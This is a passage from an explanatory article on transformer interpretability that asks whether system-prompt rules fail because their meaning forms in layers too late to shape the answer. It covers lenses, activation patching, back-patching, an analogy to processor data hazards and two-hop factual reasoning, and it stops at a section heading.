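# When Instructions Reach a Transformer's Layers Too Late to Shape Its Answer

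## How a transformer builds an answer, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a program that continues text. Almost all current ones are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed series of processing steps called layers and produce one short piece of new text after the last layer. Companies that build products on these models steer them largely in plain language. They write a system prompt, which comes before anything the user types and contains standing instructions such as "answer only from the attached documents" or "never mention our competitor by name".

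Models sometimes break a rule even when their internal state carries clear traces of it. For example, a support assistant might name a competitor that its system prompt forbids it to mention. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a similar but minor case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They instructed a chat model not to have a certain thought, and when it failed, the word "damn" appeared in their readout of its internal state. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model used a word its prompt had forbidden. In those cases, the model's late layers favoured the word more strongly than they did when the prompt contained no prohibition.

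Timing might explain some of these failures. Layers run in order, and an early layer cannot use what a later layer computes in the same pass. Suppose a 32-layer model selects a name between layers 12 and 20, but identifies that the rule covers that name only at layer 24. That information would come too late to affect the selection. Do system-prompt rules, corrections from retrieved documents and prohibitions fail in this way?

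Several other failures look the same from outside as an instruction that arrives too late. A rule may act in time but too weakly to suppress a favoured answer (weak suppression). Later layers may replace a correct intermediate answer (late override). Or researchers may be able to decode the rule from the model's internal state even though it has little effect on the computation (encoded but not acted on). Telling these failures apart requires knowing what information each layer has to work with and interpreting the measurements cautiously.

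### From tokens to a next word

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and every layer then adds another vector to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately and does much of the recall of stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard update, which in slightly rearranged form is

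$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}(h_l) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(h_l + \mathrm{Attn}(h_l)\big)$$

where $h_l$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens after layer $l$, and $h_0$ for the vectors that enter at the bottom. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because each layer only adds, the stream at any height equals the original token vector plus everything the layers below have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel and point out that information in it persists until some layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that a few components do this by writing the negative of what they find. So a trace of a rule can sit in the stream for many layers without any of them putting it to use.

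A question token can access a rule only through attention. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the reading token, and a key and a value vector for every token it may read from. It scores each pair by the dot product of query and key, divides the score by the square root of the number of dimensions in those vectors, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The reading token then receives the weighted sum of the values. Queries, keys and values are all computed from the residual stream at the start of the layer.

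After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### Up and to the right

The causal mask lets each token read from itself and earlier tokens, but not later ones. If the tokens are columns and the layers are rows, with the input at the bottom, the computation forms a grid with one vector in each cell. For Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, the grid has 34 layers and each vector has 2,560 numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer for this grid in which a user can edit any cell and see which others change. An edit can affect only cells in higher layers, either in the same column or in columns to the right.

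The table shows a toy model with four layers. A researcher changes the vector of token 2 after layer 2. Token 5 does not exist yet in that pass. The model generates it from the top of token 4's column and processes it in the next pass.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 4 | same | can change | can change | can change | can change |
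| After layer 3 | same | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| After layer 2 | same | **edited** | same | same | only if the new word differs |
| After layer 1 | same | same | same | same | only if the new word differs |
| Input | same | same | same | same | only if the new word differs |

Tokens 3 and 4 stay the same at layer 2, the very height of the edit, because layer 2 reads what layer 1 left behind. The lower right corner holds the only way back down. Whatever the top layers worked out at token 4 can reach the bottom of the stack again only after the model has turned it into a word, and a word carries far less than the vector it came from. (Some experimental designs add other downward connections.)

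A system prompt comes first in the text, so later tokens can read the words of its rule from the start, but the model needs several layers to work out what those words mean together. A later token at layer $l$ can read only what the layers below $l$ have computed from the rule. At layer 1, a question token can read little more than separate representations of "never", "mention" and a name. If the model needs twelve layers to combine these into something like "this name is off limits", a question token can read the combination only from layer 13 onward. Whether this delay does any harm depends on how much of the answer the first twelve layers have already determined.

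The mask also prevents the rule's tokens from attending to the question, so their vectors are the same whatever the user asks. The model can therefore determine that the rule applies to this question only at the question's tokens or after them, and in a later layer than the information it uses.

### Reading a vector

The simplest instrument is the logit lens. A researcher takes the vector at some layer, skips all the layers above, and applies the model's own final decoding step:

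$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's last rescaling step, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at layer $l$, and repeating the calculation at each layer shows how the top-ranked word changes. But the final step is designed for vectors in the final layer's format, and middle layers may arrange the same information differently, so gibberish at layer 8 may result only from this difference in format. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

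The tuned lens addresses the mismatch by giving each layer a small learned translation, so that the readout becomes $W_U(A_l h_l + b_l)$. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes earlier layers legible, but the translation learns to predict the final output and can hide the steps leading to it, which is a drawback for studying timing. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more aggressively than the logit lens does.

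Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens to recover those steps. For each layer, they measure how a small change to a vector would alter the final-layer vectors at the same token and all later ones, then average the results over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix $J_l$, and the readout for a vector $h_l$ is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l))$. The readout lists the words that the vector tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. The lens can only detect concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Averaging also makes it less accurate for some words. Zahedi and colleagues found that it works well for names but poorly for words with many senses.

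The layer at which a model seems to "work out" something depends heavily on the lens used, and can shift by half the network. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma prompts of the form "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the Jacobian lens typically placed the state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. When a lens first shows an answer at a late layer, that is therefore weak evidence that the model computed it late.

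A linear probe is a small classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh_l + b)$, that a researcher trains on labelled vectors to predict some property, such as whether the prompt contained a certain rule. High accuracy means that the layer holds information that a simple formula can use to recover the property. The probe may still be detecting something merely correlated with the property, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and report the difference in accuracy.

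With all four tools, what an observer can decode may differ from what the model uses, and the Dallas prompts show how large the difference can be. An observer can decode "Texas" at the Dallas token and, from layer 23, at the last token of the prompt, but decoding alone doesn't show which of the two the model uses to find the capital. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped one state for another at the city token, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the last token produced the new capital in at most 8%, and on the Dallas prompt it made the model output "California" instead of a capital.

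Information can also affect an answer when the Jacobian lens doesn't reveal it. On prompts asking for a word's antonym or French translation, the lens ranked that word only about 200th at its own token in layer 4. Yet replacing the token's whole vector with one from a prompt about a different word changed the answer in 80% of antonym cases and 88% of translations. A rule may therefore already be present at a layer where the lens doesn't show it.

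### Changing a vector

That last test is an instance of activation patching, the field's main tool for establishing that a model uses a piece of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal vectors. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one vector with its saved counterpart, and see whether the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris. Patching vectors from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests which vectors suffice to restore it, while patching in the other direction tests which are necessary to keep it. The two tests can disagree. If an answer needs both the rule and the name it covers, restoring only one of them won't bring the answer back. If the model holds two usable copies of the rule, breaking only one of them won't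 change the answer.

Repeating the patch at each successive layer shows when the model uses the patched information. In Zahedi and colleagues' capital-city prompts, replacing the vector for "Russia" with one for "Japan" changed the answer from Moscow to Tokyo at every layer up to 21. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed Moscow because later tokens had already read what they needed. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) reports the same pattern in three Llama models, where replacing the vectors of a task's keywords often changed the answer up to a certain layer but rarely after it. The layers in which question tokens read the context they need form a critical window, and a late-arrival failure can occur only if the information forms after that window closes.

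A patch that changes nothing is hard to interpret. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, patching a single position in any layer from 0 to 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. The instruction still had a clear effect later on, because the upper layers could still read it from other positions. Models also have backup components that compensate when a researcher disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Every patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher tried.

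Successful patches need checking as well, because almost any disturbance will sometimes produce the right answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), researchers replaced some 65,000 successful patches on school mathematics problems with random vectors of the same length, and about a fifth still succeeded. Grant and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions also often push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, where normally dormant pathways can produce the expected answer.

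Researchers don't yet know how common this is. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for signs of it in unmodified models and found them in at most 0.8% of successful interventions on GPT-2 and Pythia. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found them in about 30% of the successful interventions of one specially optimised kind on a grammar task. Their check can miss pathways in which every single unit stays within its normal range, so the low figures are only partly reassuring.

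Researchers use attention ablation to find the layers at which one token needs information from another. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) set the attention score between two chosen tokens to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. They did this across seven neighbouring layers at a time because the transfer is usually spread over several. If blocking layers 8 to 14 makes the answer wrong but blocking layers 20 to 26 does not, the transfer that mattered happened in the earlier layers. The method blocks only the direct route between the two tokens, so a token in between may already have collected the information and can pass it on. The blocked weight also goes to the remaining tokens, so the receiving token takes in more from them.

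Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues introduced in the same work, comes closest to testing whether a result formed too late to be used. They record a token's vector at a later layer, copy it into an earlier layer at the same token of the same prompt, and rerun the layers above. A result that formed too late can then be processed by layers that had already run. This corrected many of the model's wrong answers to two-step questions, but Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. They say this is not a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair to choose.

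The effect is smaller when measured against a control. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026), researchers tried 78 pairs of layers, kept the two best, and compared each with a control patch that used the vector from another prompt with a different answer. Copying from layer 16 to layer 13 gave 36.7% correct against 29.0% for the control in the first run, and 38.8% against 36.0% in the second. Copying from layer 19 to layer 10 gave a negligible gain in the first run and a gain of almost nine points in the second. In a third run, the first pair again had the larger gain. The researchers concluded that effects of this size do not reliably show where a model computes the second step.

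*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers a different explanation for the successes. It proposes that the lower layers had recalled the needed fact too weakly, and that the injected vector makes the fact more likely to be recalled. A repaired answer is equally consistent with this explanation and with late arrival. Distinguishing them requires independent evidence of whether the information was absent from the layers that needed it or present there but too weak.

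## Data hazards in processors and their counterparts in a transformer

A processor saves time by starting each instruction before the previous one has finished, so an instruction can read a value before the processor has updated it. Processor designers call this problem a data hazard. They distinguish several kinds, each with its own remedies, and some of these distinctions carry over to transformers.

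### A stale value in a five-stage pipeline

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, which are small named storage slots. The University of San Francisco's *Processor Pipeline Hazards* describes a design in which each instruction passes through five stages, each taking one clock cycle. The processor fetches the instruction, decodes it while reading its registers, does the arithmetic, accesses memory if necessary, and writes the result to a register. Instructions overlap as on an assembly line, so three of them take seven cycles instead of fifteen.

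Overlapping instructions can produce wrong results. In an example from lecture slides at the University of Virginia, one register, here called A, starts at 800 and another, B, starts at 900. The first instruction adds A to B, which should make B 1,700. The second adds B to A, which should make A 2,500.

| Cycle | First instruction: B = B + A | Second instruction: A = A + B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch | |
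| 2 | read A = 800, B = 900 | fetch |
| 3 | add: 1,700 | read A = 800, B = **900** |
| 4 | (no memory access) | add: 1,700 |
| 5 | write 1,700 to B | (no memory access) |
| 6 | | write 1,700 to A |

The second instruction reads B two cycles before the new value arrives, so A ends up 800 too low. This is a read-after-write hazard. The simplest remedy is to stall, or hold the second instruction back until B is up to date. Forwarding is faster. The sum 1,700 already exists at the end of cycle 3, so an extra wire can carry it straight to the second instruction's addition in cycle 4. A compiler can also reorder the program so that unrelated instructions fill the gap.

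Forwarding fails when the value does not exist yet. A number loaded from memory is available only at the end of the load's fourth stage, during the same cycle that the next instruction needs it for arithmetic. In this case, called a load-use hazard, the processor must stall for one cycle before it can forward the number. A control hazard arises at a jump because the processor fetches further instructions before it has determined where the program will continue. If it has fetched the wrong ones, it flushes them, replacing them with blanks before they can write anything.

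Two other hazards involve overwriting. In a write-after-read hazard, a later instruction overwrites a register before an earlier one has read the old value. In a write-after-write hazard, two writes to one register happen in the wrong order and the outdated value remains. Neither can occur in this pipeline, where every instruction reads in the second stage and writes in the fifth, but both can occur in processors that run instructions out of order. Register renaming prevents both by giving each write a new physical register. It can't prevent a read-after-write hazard, because the later instruction needs the earlier one's result.

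The Virginia slides also distinguish dependencies from hazards. A dependency means that one instruction needs another's result. It becomes a hazard only if the pipeline would deliver that result too late. The slides give a pair of instructions whose dependency is a hazard in a five-stage pipeline but not in a four-stage one. Similarly, every model's answer may depend on a rule, while only some models work out the rule too late.

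### What carries over to a transformer

Researchers have already borrowed some of these terms, such as "race condition" for words that a model reads before their meaning is settled. No published work seems to map the full set of hazards onto a transformer, so the mapping in this table is a proposal.

| Hazard | Nearest counterpart in a transformer | Processor's remedy | Nearest counterpart of the remedy |
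|---|---|---|---|
| Read-after-write | A layer needs a result that only a higher layer computes | Stall, forward or reorder | Add tokens before the answer, send late results back to early layers, or train the model to compute the result lower down |
| Load-use | An MLP recalls a fact in layer 10, so other tokens can read it only from layer 11 | Stall, then forward | Place the layers that use the fact higher up |
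| Write-after-read | A layer cancels a signal before a higher layer has used it | Rename | Keep signals in separate directions of the residual stream |
| Write-after-write | Two layers push an answer's score in opposite directions | Rename | None, because the pushes add up |
| Control | Early layers develop an answer from a reading of the text that later layers reject | Flush | A later layer writes the negative of the rejected material |

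The analogy fails in three ways, the first of which is timing. Hazards arise because a processor overlaps the execution of instructions, and a transformer's layers do not overlap. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (Poperszky, 2026) states formally that a layer cannot begin until the layer below has finished both its attention and its feed-forward step. A layer therefore never reads a half-finished value. If a value it needs is missing, the weights compute that value only in a higher layer, and they do so in every run of the same prompt. A closer comparison is a program that uses a variable before setting it, which gives the wrong result on any processor, even one that handles hazards correctly.

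Residual writes also add to the stream instead of replacing what is there. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes an extreme case in which theoretical constructions have unlimited room and each layer typically writes only to components that are still zero. Each component then receives one value, which every later layer can read. This amounts to perfect register renaming. Trained models have limited room, and nothing guarantees that each component receives only one value.

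Nothing in a transformer detects a hazard. In a processor, a circuit compares the registers each instruction reads and writes, and when they conflict, it stalls the later instruction or forwards the result that instruction needs. An attention head's weights always add up to one, so if the rule it would respond to hasn't formed yet, the head returns a mixture of whatever else is there, and the next layer processes that mixture as usual.

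Of the four failures, late arrival corresponds to the read-after-write hazard, while weak suppression and late override both involve competing contributions that add together. An instruction that is encoded but not acted on resembles a register that the program sets correctly but never reads, which is not a hazard.

### Two toy models

Consider an eight-layer model with the rule "never name Acme". Suppose its layers need four steps to combine the rule's words into one signal meaning "Acme is off limits". At the last token of the question, a head in layer 3 lowers Acme's score by 4 if it reads that signal. Let $r_l$ be 1 if the signal exists after layer $l$ and 0 if it does not. A head in layer $l$ reads what layer $l-1$ left behind, so in layer 3 its effect is

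$$-4\,r_2 = 0.$$

The rule has no effect because no head in layers 4 to 8 responds to its signal, even though a probe on the rule's tokens would detect the signal perfectly in those layers. If a researcher back-patches the rule's vectors from layer 4 to layer 2, the head that responds to the signal lowers the score by 4. If that head were in layer 5, it would lower the score without the patch.

Now suppose that the rule does act, but only in layer 7. By then Acme leads the only alternative by 3 logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. With two options and a lead of $d$, the probability of naming Acme is

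$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

which is 95% for a lead of 3. If layer 7 pushes Acme down by 2, the lead shrinks to 1 and the probability is still 73%. If it pushes by 4, Acme falls behind by 1 and the probability drops to 27%. Both pushes come equally late, and only the weaker one fails. Lateness alone therefore doesn't decide the outcome.

A late change to the name's score works here because the score can still change until the last layer. It would not work if the middle layers had already used Acme to look up something else, such as the company's phone number, because lowering the name's score in layer 7 would not affect the phone number.

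Late layers in real models have an advantage in such a contest because more of what they write survives to the final readout. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how much of a written vector's direction survives in a 12-layer model. A write before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction, and a write in the last third keeps up to eight tenths, although the top layer itself preserves less. Late layers also have a handicap, because the residual stream's norm grows as layers add to it, so an update of the same size changes its direction less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that layers' contributions in Llama 3.1 70B, relative to the size of the stream, drop sharply around the middle and grow again only in the last few layers.

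### How much layers depend on fresh input

If most layers could work just as well with slightly outdated input, late arrival would seldom matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this by accident, because their aim was speed. When a company splits a large model across several chips, the chips must exchange results after every module (each attention or MLP step), and they sit idle in the meantime. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Ladder-Residual*, let each module start without the output of the one just before it:

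$$\text{standard: } x_{i+1} = x_i + h_{i+1}(x_i) \qquad\quad \text{Ladder: } x_{i+1} = x_i + h_{i+1}(x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream after module $i$, and $h_{i+1}$ is the next module. The missing output still enters the stream, but one module later. This made a 70-billion-parameter model about 30% faster on eight chips.

Models trained this way from the start scored slightly lower than standard ones. With 1 billion parameters, the Ladder model averaged 58.9% on six benchmarks, against 60.0% for a standard model. With 3 billion, it averaged 62.9% against 64.1%. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewired the upper half of an already trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without retraining it, its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 68% to 63%, but its score on school mathematics fell from 85% to 11%. Retraining on 3 billion tokens, a small amount by the standards of the field,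 brought mathematics back to 80% and the average over nine tests to its old level.

A trained model can depend heavily on fresh input, even though the architecture does not require it and modest retraining can remove most of the dependence. The collapse may exaggerate how much each layer depends on the last, because small errors accumulate over the many tokens of a mathematics solution, while in the knowledge test the model only chooses among given options. The delay was only one module, about half a layer, and a rule that forms ten layers late is a much harder case.

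Poperszky tried longer delays in six-layer models trained on simple children's stories, with some feed-forward blocks adding their output to the stream two layers late. The delay did no measurable harm. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 6.50 with the delay and 6.52 without it. Poperszky also proposed a counterpart of the processor's guess-and-flush for ordinary transformers, which nobody has tested yet. A layer would start early on outdated input, and the system would rerun it if the missing update turned out to be large.

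In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), researchers swapped neighbouring layers in trained models. Csordás and colleagues report that models tolerated this well except at the very bottom and top, and that mathematics is the notable exception in experiments of this kind. That fits the collapse of the converted Llama.

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the lower half strongly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the upper half changed later layers much less, but affected the word the model was about to produce just as much. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, the upper half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top.

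This second result matters most for instructions because a system prompt consists entirely of earlier tokens. If its meaning formed only in the upper half of the network, later tokens would hardly use it. Csordás and colleagues also tested how long Llama 3.1 8B needs a token's vector by replacing it with an uninformative average at successive layers. An arithmetic example was consistent with the earlier result, since every token mattered until about the middle layers and hardly at all after that. The result was less clear for a two-step factual question. These tests used only a handful of prompts and no system-prompt rules, so they show where a critical window may close but not that the meaning of rules forms too late for it.

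A bigger model apparently would not have more time to apply an instruction. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative height matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. If a rule forms 60% of the way up and the layers that should use it sit at 40%, adding layers may only increase the number of layers between them.

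*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The study looked for the height at which layers switch from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. In all but one of 36 combinations of model and task, the switch came between 56% and 75% of the way up. Neither harder problems nor training on long written reasoning moved it consistently. But the exact height depends on the definition. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on school mathematics, this measure gives layer 46, while two measures based on the logit lens give layers 57 and 59.

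Late arrival may do less harm if many layers do similar work. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most middle layers of the Pythia models rotate the residual stream by similar small angles, and that deeper models take smaller steps. They also estimated that the part of the prediction error that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Both findings are consistent with many similar layers averaging out one another's errors, with little step-by-step construction. If that is right, a result that forms too late for layer 14 to use might still be useful to a similar layer 16.

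But these are averages over ordinary text, and a rule that applies to one word in a thousand would barely affect them. Csordás and colleagues also found a few pairs of layers in which the higher one builds directly on the lower one's output, sometimes at a different token, so the order of those two layers matters.

### Signals that disappear again

Information can also disappear before it is used. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous layer wrote, most clearly in the lower two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between the two layers' writes is about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. If the two vectors are equally long,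 the second removes a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern.

To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down, and the opposition grew and shrank roughly in proportion. Of the directions a layer writes most strongly, the next layer cancels some almost completely and reinforces others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several possible interpretations and that the next layer, having gathered more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this explanation directly.

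In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe a process at the level of whole words that resembles guessing and flushing in a processor. Early layers favour very common words, which Gupta and colleagues interpret as statistical guesses, and later layers replace these with words that suit the context. In Oskin's measurements, however, most predictions reach the format of the final readout only in the last few layers, so an early top-ranked word may not be a guess that the model is using.

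A layer can remove a signal that an earlier layer wrote. In a small four-layer model, one head in the first layer writes a signal that stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six heads write almost exactly its negative. Hiding the signal from those six heads stopped most of the cancelling. A rule that forms after such a removal could not be combined with the erased signal, even though the rule would be present at the right layer. However, a signal that disappears from a readout may still be in the residual stream. Oskin found that the bottom two layers move the input word out of the directions that represent words and into others.

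### Telling late arrival from the other failures

Late arrival makes three predictions, and a convincing case needs all of them:

- The information appears late, and several tools agree on this.
- Blocking the question's tokens from reading it, from that layer upward, changes nothing.
- Moving it earlier repairs the answer, and controls do not. Suitable controls are vectors from prompts with an unrelated rule and random vectors of the same length. The researcher should choose the two layers in advance.

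The other failures predict different results.

| Test | Late arrival | Weak suppression | Late override | Encoded but not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the information appear? | After the layers that need it | In time | In time, and the right answer leads in the middle layers | In time |
| Block it from that layer upward | No change | The unwanted answer gains | The right answer loses its early lead | Little change |
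| Strengthen it in the layers that should use it | Nothing there to strengthen | Repairs the answer | Helps only if it outweighs the later push | Little change |
| Copy it from a later layer to an earlier one | Repairs the answer | May repair it by adding strength | Later layers still displace the answer | Little change |
| Remove the late layers' push toward the wrong answer | No repair, because the answer was settled earlier | Helps only if that push tipped the balance | Repairs the answer | No repair, unless that push decided the answer |

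Blocking the information alone can't show whether an instruction arrived too late or was encoded but not acted on, because the model isn't using the information in either case. Only moving it to an earlier layer can distinguish the two. The move changes the answer if the layers there have learned to use such a signal, and has no effect if no layer has.

Moving the rule can't distinguish late arrival from weak suppression, because the copy may only add strength. Strengthening the rule helps, but a negative result is hard to interpret. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer's opposition grows as fast as an amplified signal until the amplification exceeds about a factor of two. A modest boost might therefore fail even if the rule arrived in time but was too weak, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly reject weak suppression as the explanation.

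## Two-step questions whose first step finishes too late

Two-step factual questions are the best-studied candidate for late arrival, though they don't involve instructions. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to recall from its weights that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Texas its bridge entity. The model can't look up the second fact until it has found the bridge entity. If it answers without first writing "Texas", both lookups have to happen in a single pass through the layers.

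Models often know both facts and still fail to combine them, though the failure rate varies widely. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", which models had to answer without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-hop questions correctly and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions, they scored 7% and 34%.

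### Lower layers for the first hop, upper layers for the second

Biran and colleagues looked for the layers in which each lookup happens. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave them to six models with 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they dropped the questions it could still answer without the starting name or the first relation. For example, a model that completes "the spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" can answer the full question without using the song title "Imagine". From each model's remaining questions, they drew 172 to 656 that it answered correctly and 202 to 595 that it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

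Their main tool was Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to put a vector into words. A researcher copies the vector into a placeholder at the end of an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model then continues with a description of Texas, the vector counts as encoding Texas. At the last token of the starting name, this method found the bridge in 41% to 78% of questions, typically first in the lower layers. The final answer appeared in higher layers, at the last token of the prompt. For questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5.

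Biran and colleagues concluded that lower layers resolve the first hop, middle layers carry the result to the last token, and upper layers resolve the second hop. This could explain why a model fails two-hop questions about facts it has learned. When a question names Texas, the name is available from the bottom layer, so any layer that stores the state's capital can supply it. In the two-hop question, the name becomes available only partway up, and the model can't retrieve the capital if the layers that store it are below that point.

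A bridge can therefore form too late in two ways. It may form later than usual on questions the model gets wrong, or it may form at the usual layer while the second fact is stored in earlier layers. The table shows the evidence for the first and the results of back-patching. The layer numbers are averages over the questions where Patchscopes found the bridge.

| Model | Layers | Bridge first found, right answers | Bridge first found, wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired by patching the starting name | Wrong answers repaired by patching the last token |
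|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

In four models, the bridge came 0.2 to 3 layers later in failures than in successes, and in the other two it came slightly earlier. This modestly supports the idea that failures involve an unusually late first hop.

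Biran and colleagues also found that in five of the six models, information began to reach the last token earlier in failures. A late bridge would then be more likely to miss the transfer. But part of the difference may come from their criterion, which was looser for failures. When the model answered correctly, they counted a connection as critical only if blocking it made the answer wrong. When the model answered incorrectly, any change in the text was enough.

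### What the 66% counts

If the second hop fails for lack of layers, rerunning some of them should help. Back-patching reruns them, and it corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers.

These figures are upper bounds, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and an 80-layer model offers 3,160. The rate is what someone could achieve if they already knew each answer and picked the best pair for each question. Most pairs would repair far fewer questions if the same pair were used for all of them.

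Accidents also add up over so many attempts. Suppose each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer for reasons unrelated to timing. If the attempts were independent, the share of questions repaired by accident would be

$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%,$$

which happens to equal the LLaMA 3 8B figure for the starting name. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the attempts are far from independent and the true share would be lower, but it takes a control to find out how much lower. The controlled test in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* found only small and unstable gains. Biran and colleagues also report that all previously correct answers survived back-patching. This too means only that at least one pair left each of them intact.

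The repairs fit the timing account only partly. The highest rate, 66%, comes from Pythia 6.9B, where the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. In the four LLaMA models, patching the last token repaired more questions than patching the starting name. The successful patches at the last token tended to use vectors from upper layers, where the second hop has already produced its result. Patchscopes could find the correct answer at that token in 33% to 65% of the failures. Copying such a vector downward may therefore strengthen an answer that was already present but too weak, without any new lookup.

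### Answers that become readable before the bridge

*Layer-Order Inversion* develops this alternative and questions whether the hops run in order. It applies Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. If each hop had to wait for the previous one, the first bridge should always become readable before the final answer.

In correctly answered two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer on average. In Llama 3, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. With four hops, the final answer appeared first, at layer 4.2, and the first bridge followed at layer 5.6. Among individual questions in which both were readable, the answer came first in 37% of those with two hops, 46% of those with three and 70% of those with four.

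They propose that the lower layers recall many associated facts at once, with varying strength, and that attention in the upper layers selects among them. On this account, the model answers wrongly when recall or selection is too weak. In line with this, the entities from later hops were harder to find in the lower layers when the model got the question wrong. They therefore explain back-patching as a boost to weak recall, but they did not run it themselves.

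The reversal is less certain than the percentages suggest. Patchscopes output from low layers is noisy, and a common name, such as a country's, can appear by chance. The researchers therefore discarded the 90% of outputs least related to the question. Llama 3 still showed the reversal after this filtering, but with one version of the filter the gap was less than 0.2 layers. GPT-J showed no reversal on average. In four-hop questions, its first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 and the final answer at layer 9.5.

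A model might also produce an early answer without using it. To check, the researchers ran each question a second time with noise added to the starting name and copied single vectors from that run into the normal one. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few tokens in the lower layers reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the starting name did. In Llama 3, the stronger model, this had much less effect than disturbing the starting name. The early answer seems to matter mainly when a model is weak or the chain is long.

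### Separating order from strength

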